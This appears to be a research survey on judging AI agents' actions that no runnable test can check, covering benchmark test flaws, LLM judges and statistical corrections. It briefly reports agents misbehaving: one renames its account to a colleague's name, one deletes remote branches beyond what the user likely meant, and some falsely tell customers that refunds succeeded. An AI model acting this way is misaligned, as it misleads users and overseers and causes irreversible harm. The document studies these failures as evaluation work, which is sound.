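# Deciding on AI agents' actions when their effects cannot be tested by running something

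## Why some agent actions have no runnable test

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, filling in web forms, querying databases or sending messages. For example, a system that logs in and cancels a hotel booking is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to cancel one. When an agent changes software, people can usually check its work by running the software. Many other actions can't be checked this way before they take effect. Somebody has to decide, without being able to try the action first, whether to let an agent delete data that looks unused, write to a customer, advise a patient or change a refund policy.

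*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that software engineering accounted for almost half of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model). The paper also notes that experience with agents in software may be a poor guide to other fields, because people can run code to see if it works, whereas verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

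### What a test is made of

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions on a task and what it observed after each one. The trajectory may not match the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An executable test is a program that someone runs to check whether an action had the intended effect. For the flight, a short database query is enough. For code, the usual example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from popular Python projects. Graders run the project's tests on the agent's fix. The fix is accepted only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

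*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a research review, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the *oracle*, which determines whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that recognizes leap years. If the function returns false for 1900, checking that answer requires some authority, here the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is not a leap year unless it is also divisible by 400. The other three parts are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is hard.

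This problem long predates AI agents. Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" systems in 1982, according to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022). One workaround, the pseudo-oracle, is to run several separately written programs for the same specification on the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. This fails when the programs share a mistake, because they then agree on the wrong output.

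Besides a computer to run it on, testing an action requires a harmless place to try it, a result that arrives before the decision is due, and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the result is correct. People can prepare some of this in advance. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking code by reading it is tedious, but anyone with good test cases can check a new solution quickly. For some actions, though, at least one of these requirements can't be met, however much people prepare.

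### Six reasons a test can be missing

**The effect occurs outside any sandbox.** A sandbox is an isolated copy of a computer system where an agent can do damage without affecting anyone. Code can usually run inside one. But when an agent instructs a bank to pay an invoice, the sandbox may include a copy of the company's ledger but not of the bank.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which only two of an agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The two outside changes were the renaming and the misdirected message. Restoring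 the agent's own earlier state would have left the account renamed. No harm resulted because the company was simulated, but in a real one both changes would have taken effect immediately.

**The effect appears only after weeks.** A purchasing agent cuts a restaurant's delivery to save cash, and the restaurant orders less the next month. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) includes this kind of delay in a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. If deliveries to a customer fall 10% short for three weeks, the business loses two-thirds of that customer's volume. Some losses are never recorded, since a sales log has no entry for a shopper who found an empty shelf.

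Even when the consequences showed up in the data, recent models rarely identified their cause in time. In 69 of 323 simulated quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries, the agents wrote that falling orders were connected to their own shortfalls. In only 12 did they also protect all six business customers within three days. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the decline to outside demand on day 33 and switched on the protection on day 71. A test on the day of the purchase would have had nothing to measure. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) uses the phrase "delayed ground truth" for situations where someone has to score a decision now but can grade it only later. The delay can be much longer than a quarter. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to verify.

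**The effect depends on how other people react.** After a support agent sends an apology and a voucher, the customer may calm down or may post the exchange online. Developers often test such agents against a second language model that plays the customer, but this only shows how simulated customers behave.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated customers differ from real people. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details up front, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance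 to human users, the best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1, since superseded) scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Newer models may do better, though Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general capability were not reliably more faithful as customers.

**Measuring the effect of some actions would require comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise.** When an agent offers a wavering subscriber a discount and she stays, she might have stayed at full price anyway. If $Y(1)$ is the outcome when the agent acts and $Y(0)$ is the outcome when it does not, the effect of the action is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same subscriber at the same moment.

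Oversight has the same problem. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, ask whether reviewing an agent's next step improves the final result, and define the answer as

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid h],$$

the average difference between reviewing and not reviewing, given the history $h$ up to that point. Recorded trajectories alone cannot supply it. Their remedy is to toss a fair coin at each eligible step, review or let the action through accordingly, and average over many runs. That gives a sound estimate for a class of similar decisions. It still leaves open what would have happened in any particular case.

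A simulator's operators can rewind it and try a different action, which a real wholesaler cannot do. Bansal and colleagues replayed weeks in which two models had noted that they should restock but mostly had not. Placing the noted orders raised the quarter's value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

**The criterion requires judgment.** *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) compares two obligations. A few lines of code can settle whether "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no amount of code can settle whether "the disclosure is adequate". The difference has little to do with difficulty, since a condition that code can settle may be tedious to check, and one that needs judgment may be obvious to anyone who reads the document. Many real rules contain both kinds of condition. When a condition needs judgment, the action can be complete and its result plainly visible, but there is still no test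 oracle to decide whether the result meets the condition.

**Sometimes the only complete test of an irreversible action is to take it.** For example, the only complete test of whether anybody needs a file is to delete it and see whether anyone complains. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible when the software that runs the agent cannot, by itself, restore the earlier state. Its examples include sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. Reversibility comes in degrees, and this problem arises with the least reversible actions.

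Such actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls using only the context that came with each one. It also doesn't measure how much harm each mistake would do.

### An invented example: the unused backups

In a hypothetical case, a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent finds 1,000 old backups that look unused and proposes deleting them.

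Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

A program can check that the backups exist, add up what they cost, and confirm from the access logs that nothing has read them for 90 days. It can also search the company's scheduled jobs for any mention of them. After the deletion, it can confirm that the files are gone and that the bill has fallen.

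No program can establish that nobody will need the backups. An auditor may ask in March for last year's accounts, or an engineer may discover that a fault has been corrupting every newer backup since the summer. Going 90 days without a read is weak evidence that a backup is unneeded, because people keep backups for emergencies and a perfectly good one can go unread for years.

Several of the reasons above apply at once. Any harm would come late and would depend on what auditors and engineers do. Testing the action fully would mean deleting the backups. Someone also has to judge how small a chance of needing a backup is small enough to ignore for the money saved. The tests that can be run would all pass. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates the effect an agent intends from the effect it brings about, and notes that a test passes if it does not cover the part that the action damaged. For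 example, a check that the files are gone would pass even if an auditor later needed them.

### Two kinds of error, and a trap in the vocabulary

A verifier is anything that returns a verdict on an agent's work, whether a test, a model or a person. It can make a false acceptance, which lets through bad work or a harmful action, or a false rejection, which refuses good work or a harmless action. The resulting damage also depends on the base rate, the share of proposals that are bad before anyone checks them.

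Suppose, with made-up counts, that a verifier rules on all 1,000 proposed backup deletions, and five years later 50 of the backups turn out to have been needed. The base rate of needed backups is then 5%.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletion (somebody needs the backup) | 10 false acceptances | 40 correct refusals | 50 |
| Harmless deletion (nobody does) | 855 correct acceptances | 95 false rejections | 950 |
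| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

This verifier accepts 20% of the harmful deletions (10 of 50) and refuses 10% of the harmless ones (95 of 950). The same errors make up about 1.2% of all the deletions it accepts (10 of 865) and about 70% of all those it refuses (95 of 135). An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which group of deletions it is a share of.

With base rate $b$, false-acceptance rate $\alpha$ and false-rejection rate $\beta$, the share of accepted actions that are harmful is

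$$\frac{b\alpha}{b\alpha + (1-b)(1-\beta)}.$$

If the base rate rises to 20% and the verifier does not change, that share rises from 1.2% to 5.3%. A verifier that did well with a careful agent may therefore let through far more harm with a careless one.

Papers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which studies models that grade finished code, a false positive is failed work that the grader accepts. In Anthropic's account of auto mode, which blocks dangerous commands before they run, a false positive is a harmless action that the system blocks, and a dangerous action that it lets through is a false negative. The verifier in the table has a false-positive rate of 20% by Li's usage and 10% by Anthropic's. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid this confusion.

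Filling in such a table with real data requires a reference standard, which is a verdict to count the verifier's errors against. That standard can itself be wrong, and Li treats even test results as reference standards rather than as the truth. For the backups, we would have to wait five years to see whether anyone asked for a file, and we would still miss an engineer who needed one but didn't ask because she knew it was gone.

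### What remains without a test

When nobody can run a test, there are four other ways to decide how to proceed. A language model can read the proposed deletion or the finished work and judge whether it is acceptable. Programs can check some conditions and measure proxies, which are quantities available now that stand in for an outcome that is not, such as the number of days since anything last read a backup. A person can review the proposal and approve or refuse it. Or the agent can act in small or reversible steps, for instance by moving twenty of the backups to an archive for a month and continuing with the rest if nobody misses them.

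## What running a test settles and what it misses

Researchers usually measure how often a model or a person misjudges an agent's work by comparing their judgments with test results, so errors in the tests distort the measurement. Coding benchmarks are a good place to look for such errors because people have examined many patches (proposed code changes) both by running tests and by reading the code.

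### How a benchmark grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* benchmark from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved a reported problem and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the developers' fix, and kept only the requests where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. That left 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software developers screened by hand.

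The agent gets the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, but doesn't see the tests. Grading its patch then takes five steps:

1. The grading program resets the project to its state before the fix and installs it.
2. It adds the tests from the original pull request.
3. It applies the agent's patch. A patch that can't be applied scores zero.
4. It runs the tests and records which ones passed.
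5. It compares the results with two lists. Tests on the first list failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests on the second passed both before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A missing result counts as a failure, and a patch that fixes most of the problem gets no credit.

The same patch should get the same result each time, because the tests run in a container, an isolated environment with fixed versions of the supporting software. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research institute runs the benchmark, reports that the institute leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some of these tasks have tests that need network access.

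A language model that grades by reading can be much less consistent than a checking program. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three identical copies of one agent's output. The model scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a checking program gave all three the same score. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI models, and their article also promotes the company's method for building verifiers.

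### What the tests leave unchecked

Repeating a test doesn't make it more thorough. Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to confirm that their own fixes worked, and they had no reason to anticipate every way someone else's fix might fail.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text. The researchers found 25 patches that passed without the conversion, although they would fail if someone had stored the password as a number.

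The choice of tests also limits which errors a run can catch. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's test files on passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers then had a language model write new tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behavior can be equally acceptable, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. From these results, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong.

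Yu and colleagues give a higher estimate. They had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

However, on 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests wrongly required details specific to the developers' own fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the count of 2,184 still depends on the revised tests being right. The two estimates also come from different sets of agents, so it's hard to say more than that roughly a tenth to a fifth of the passing patches in these studies were probably wrong.

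### One wrong number in 38 documents

Tests for office work can have larger gaps than this, particularly when a model writes them in bulk. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 checking programs for tasks where an agent uses a computer to produce things like spreadsheets and financial memos. All 603 gave full marks to the correct answer, which is the usual test of whether a checking program works.

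The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 checking programs failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases, the program did not detect the change and gave a perfect score. In the other 13, the program detected the wrong number, but the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

The small drops come from averaging. If a document's score is

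$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the result on item $i$ and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, then getting one item wrong can lower the score by no more than that item's weight. With 20 equally weighted items, a memo with the wrong headline figure and nothing else wrong scores 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend making the key facts a pass-or-fail condition for the whole document, and trying every new check on a deliberately corrupted answer before relying on it.

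The 38 tasks came from Scale's own training data, so the result may not hold for checks that specialists write by hand. But it shows that a check can accept every correct answer and still be nearly useless for catching a serious error.

### When maintainers reviewed patches that had passed

A project's maintainers want more from a patch than passing tests. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much difference this makes. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and five models, the newest of which, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

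A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any refusal. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, though it acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual, but without the automatic checks that normally accompany a review. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

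Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also needed to know how often they would refuse work that was good enough. It included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which adjusts a rate of 34% to 50%.

On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

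The adjustment assumes that maintainers are about as likely to refuse a good patch from a model as one from a person. If they recognized some of the human patches as code already in the project, the 68% is probably too high and the gap somewhat overstated. But the gap doesn't seem to come only from objections to final details. METR also tried a looser standard that counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, and the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

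The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch. Some patches had poor code quality because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code. The most serious failures were in core functionality, where the patch contained bugs or did not properly fix the reported problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more passes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more core failures that the tests had missed.

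Given these reasons, the 24.2-point gap is not the tests' false-acceptance rate. A false acceptance is a patch that passes the tests but breaks other code or fails to fix the problem. If a patch works but is badly written, the tests are correct to pass it, because they were built to check whether it works, while the maintainer was also judging how it was written.

METR's study doesn't compare models with people on equal terms, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and it doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study also covered only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, on old problems. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning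 that an agent can resolve 60% of real problems.

To calculate the gap, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. It checked this with 31 failing patches covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on one problem. The sample was small, and it was not random because the patches came from a pilot and a later check.

### Tests that reject correct work

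Larger audits have found many more tests that are too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and flagged 61.1% because the tests might reject valid solutions. The count was deliberately cautious, since an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to flag a task. In one task, the problem report said a setting had no effect, but the test required a warning with an exact wording, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

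Removing the flagged tasks produced SWE-bench Verified, but the problem remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of how the fix was written. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem report never mentions. Any solution that used another name failed.
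- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra requirements. One pull request had fixed three separate problems, and the task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because its model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 tasks were faulty, which is at least 16% of the full 500, even if all the others are sound. Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

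OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes, but the reviewers also found tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

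OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, since its own models are among those that fail them. But Aggarwal and Hu (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, found much the same thing in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They used two language models to judge whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged Django task, the only problem reported is that a date field crashes when someone enters a huge number, but the test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0".

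Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because looser tests also let through more incorrect patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so they treat the 61% as an upper bound. If valid patches fail as often as these audits suggest, METR's assumption about failing patches was too harsh, and its 24.2-point gap may be somewhat too large.

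### When the test and the judge disagree

As a made-up example, suppose 500 of 1,000 patches are correct, and the tests accept 20% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the correct ones.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong patch | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

Suppose a judge reads all 1,000 patches and never makes a mistake. It rejects 100 of the 550 patches that passed the tests and accepts 50 of the 450 that failed. A researcher who trusts the tests would report a false-rejection rate of 18% and a false-acceptance rate of 11%, even though the tests were wrong in all 150 cases. Real judges make many mistakes too, but a disagreement with a test doesn't by itself show which of the two is wrong.

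## Judging finished work without running it

Researchers call a language model a judge when it reads finished work and decides whether it is correct.

### What a judge receives and returns

In Li's study of models that grade code, the judge received the project's name, the problem report and the agent's patch. It had no access to the tests, the rest of the project's code or the steps the agent had taken. It had to decide whether the patch would fix the problem as the maintainers would expect, pass the relevant tests and leave existing features working. It returned a few sentences of reasoning, a verdict and a probability.

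Judges of agents that work through websites or desktop programs usually receive some combination of screenshots, the list of actions and the agent's final message. A long run can produce hundreds of screenshots, so whoever builds the judge also has to choose which ones to give it.

A judge may go wrong because its input lacks the deciding fact, because it misreads a fact that is there, or because it applies a stricter or looser standard than the reference does. Its verdicts aren't fully repeatable. When Li sent 100 patches to the same three judges a second time with the same prompt, 86% to 91% of each judge's verdicts matched the first ones.

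Early results were poor. For AgentRewardBench (2025), experts labeled 1,302 web-agent trajectories. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the judges originally tested on the benchmark had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. The expert labels weren't perfect either. Pairs of experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both had labeled. Rosset and colleagues also reviewed 30 of the labeled successes by their own guidelines and considered 8 of them failures.

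### How often judges accept patches that failed the tests

Li compared newer judges' verdicts with test results, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All 35 used the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent, with different models or settings. Each submission's patches passed the tests on between 20.0% and 77.6% of 250 problems. Three judges read 8,743 of a possible 8,750 patches. An outage interrupted a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, partway through, so its results appear separately.

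| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across the 35 agents | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 60 of them are correct. At the median error rates, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts about 54 of the correct patches and 26 of the 40 wrong ones. A team that keeps only the accepted patches then has 80, and about a third of them are wrong, which is only a small improvement on the 40% without a judge. GPT-6 Sol would accept about 47 correct patches and 16 wrong ones. The wrong share would then fall to a quarter, but the team would lose 13 correct patches.

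Some of these apparent mistakes are probably errors in the tests. To estimate how many, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 of the patches and showed it the maintainers' fix and tests. Among 175 patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, it agreed with the judges on 41 (23.4%). Among 175 that had passed the tests but that most judges had rejected, it agreed with the judges on 86 (49.1%), so the false-rejection rates in particular may be too high. Adjusting for these disagreements lowers the average false-acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points, to between 34% and 57%.

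The reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li prepared the same patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labeled any when the latest version of the paper came out. Li is also the study's only author and keeps the code and individual verdicts private, so the results are hard for others to check.

### False acceptance rises with the agent's ability

The ranges in the table are wide largely because the judges accepted more failed patches from agents that did better on the tests. Strong and weak agents fail on different problems, which could make a raw comparison misleading, so Li compared how often the judges accepted each agent's failed patches with how often they accepted other agents' failed patches for the same problem. The rank correlation between this measure and the agent's test score averaged 0.82 across the three judges, where 1 would mean identical rankings.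 The gap between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents was 21 to 26 percentage points.

The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' correct patches from their incorrect ones. A follow-up with eight submissions built on different agent software, OpenHands, gave an average correlation of 0.94. It used the same 250 problems, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

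Suppose an agent improves from 60 correct patches in 100 to 80. If Gemini's error rates stayed at their medians, the share of accepted patches that were wrong would fall from 33% to 15%. If its false-acceptance rate rose to 90% as the agent improved, that share would fall only to 20%, so the accepted work would still get better, but by less than the team would expect.

None of this shows that greater ability causes the errors, because the submissions also differ in their underlying models, dates and computing budgets. One natural explanation is that a strong agent's failures are near misses that look like solutions. Li looked for signs of this by checking whether judges accept a failure more often when many other agents solved the same task. They did in the AgentRewardBench data, but on the coding problems false acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower on problems that every other agent solved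 than on problems that none did. This is only an indirect test, because the number of agents that solve a problem is a property of the problem, not of the patch.

The main study's results can't be explained by capable agents describing their work more persuasively, because the study hid the agents' closing messages from the judges. Li also tested whether these messages matter. For 2,100 patches, the judges saw the patch alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. The agent's own message changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

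*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines false success in customer-service conversations, such as an agent telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of one. False success accounted for 616 of 1,730 failures. Five judges, each tested with several prompts, were poor at separating these conversations from real successes. The best AUROC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges gave higher scores to conversations with confident phrases of completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

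However, when Advani removed the closing message, the judges still did no better than 0.65, so the message can't be the whole problem. These were also some of the hardest failures to catch, because the comparison left out all cases where the agent admitted failure. Li's experiment is better evidence about cause because it varied only the message, but it covers just code patches.

### Choosing between two versions of an agent

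Developers often use judges to decide whether to replace an agent with a newer version. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a common routine for customer-service agents. Simulated customers talk to each version, a judge scores each conversation for a few cents, and the developers release the version with the higher score.

The three Amazon researchers tested this on 25 agent configurations, using airline and retail tasks whose outcomes a program could mostly check in a database. The judge ranked the agents in nearly the same order as the checks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But some agents were much better than others, which made ranking them easy. Among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs that were far apart. The 31% is imprecise (the 95% interval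 runs from about 12% to 50%), but developers usually have to choose between agents with similar success rates.

Li asked a similar question about 20 pairs of successive coding agents, choosing the pairs before reading any of the verdicts. With three judges, this gave 60 decisions. Each decision was better, worse or inconclusive, depending on whether the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The judges and the tests led to different decisions in 11 of the 60 cases. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed an improvement where the tests were inconclusive, and in three they missed an improvement that the tests showed.

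For example, moving from one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a later one with more reasoning effort lowered the test score by 0.4 points. But GPT-5 mini scored the change as an improvement of 8.0 points, and GPT-6 Sol scored it as an improvement of 9.6 points.

Eleven disagreements in 60 is fewer than chance would produce. In Li's simulations, a judge whose errors were unrelated to the agent disagreed with the tests about a third of the time, because random errors make small differences hard to detect. Six of the eight unsupported upgrades also had slightly better test scores than their predecessors, so they may be real improvements. The risk in these cases is too much confidence in an upgrade. The tests and the judge never clearly favored different versions.

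In customer service, an AI judge can rank two agents in the wrong order. Li had four judges read 1,240 conversations by two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, the final state of the database showed that GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the verdicts of one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a confidence interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

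A single rule seems to be much of the reason. The benchmark's company policy forbids an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful retail conversation on average, while most of GPT-4o's contained no violation. The database check doesn't test for the rule, but the judge was asked whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations, but it never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

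GPT-6 Sol applied a stricter standard than the database check did, so it was not exactly wrong. A company would have to decide whether it cares about that rule before it could say which agent is better or how often the judge errs.

### Correcting a judge's score for its known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, there is a simple way to correct the success rate it reports. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $p$ be the true share of correct work, $\alpha$ the false-acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false-rejection rate. The share that the judge accepts is

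$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

because it accepts most of the correct work and some of the wrong work. Solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q - \alpha}{(1-\beta) - \alpha}.$$

In the example of 100 patches, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts 80.5% of all patches, 65.7% of incorrect ones and 90.4% of correct ones. The correction gives (0.805 − 0.657) / (0.904 − 0.657), or about 0.60, which matches the true share of correct patches, 60%.

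Measuring these error rates takes labeled work, but reusing an old version's rates for a new version of an agent can make the comparison between them less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Suppose the new version also gets 60 patches right, but its wrong patches are harder to spot and the false-acceptance rate rises by 10 points to 75.7%. The judge now accepts 84.5% of the patches. Correcting this figure with the old rates gives 0.188 / 0.247, or 76%. The new version is no better than the old one, but its uncorrected score is 4 points higher and its corrected score is 16 points higher.

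The correction removes the part of the judge's error that has stayed the same, but it also divides any change in the error rates by 0.247, which makes the change about four times as large. This divisor is small when a judge barely distinguishes good work from bad, so this kind of correction is most dangerous for the judges that most need correcting.

For Li's three judges, the typical divisor was between 0.19 and 0.38. Reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them, the corrected score was below 0% or above 100%, so Li had to replace it with the nearest possible value.

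Some of that increase is noise, because the old error rates are estimates and the division magnifies their random errors too. But in the simulations with a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the error grew by a factor of only about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with five in the real data. The increase was smaller in the AgentRewardBench data, where the average error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and in Claude Opus 5.5's partial set of coding verdicts, where it rose from 3.5 to 5.2. Bodhwani and colleagues also report that recalibrating their customer-service judge did not carry over to new cases.

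### What a small audit of current work adds

The safer approach is to label some of the new version's own work. Li recommends choosing a random sample of tasks, establishing the real outcome for both versions on each one, and then using the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to sharpen the estimate. If $D$ is the real difference between the two versions on a task and $Z$ is the difference according to the judge, the estimate is

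$$\bar{D}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\left(\bar{Z}_{\text{all}} - \bar{Z}_{\text{audit}}\right).$$

The first term is the average difference in the audited sample. The part in brackets adjusts for chance in which items were sampled. For example, if the judge's scores suggest that the sample happened to favor the new version, the estimate comes down. The weight $\lambda$ is small when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the real outcomes. Because the sample is random, the judge's bias cancels out between the two terms in brackets, even if it differs between versions.

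In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding problems, the 95% interval was 14.9 points wide using only the labels, and adding the judge narrowed it by about 5%, to 14.2 points. Both kinds of interval contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based on the judge alone, so the labels made the comparison trustworthy. Li suggests auditing at least about 40 tasks, because smaller audits gave intervals that were too narrow.

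Even a good audit needs many labeled tasks to detect a small difference between two versions of an agent. Li calculates that if the versions get different results on a quarter of tasks, reliably detecting a 5-point difference on future tasks takes about 778 labeled tasks without a judge, and about 613 with a judge as informative as the typical one in AgentRewardBench. The judge therefore saves only about a fifth of the labeling. Where no program can supply the remaining labels, they have to come from experts or from waiting to see what happens.

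### When the judge can see more

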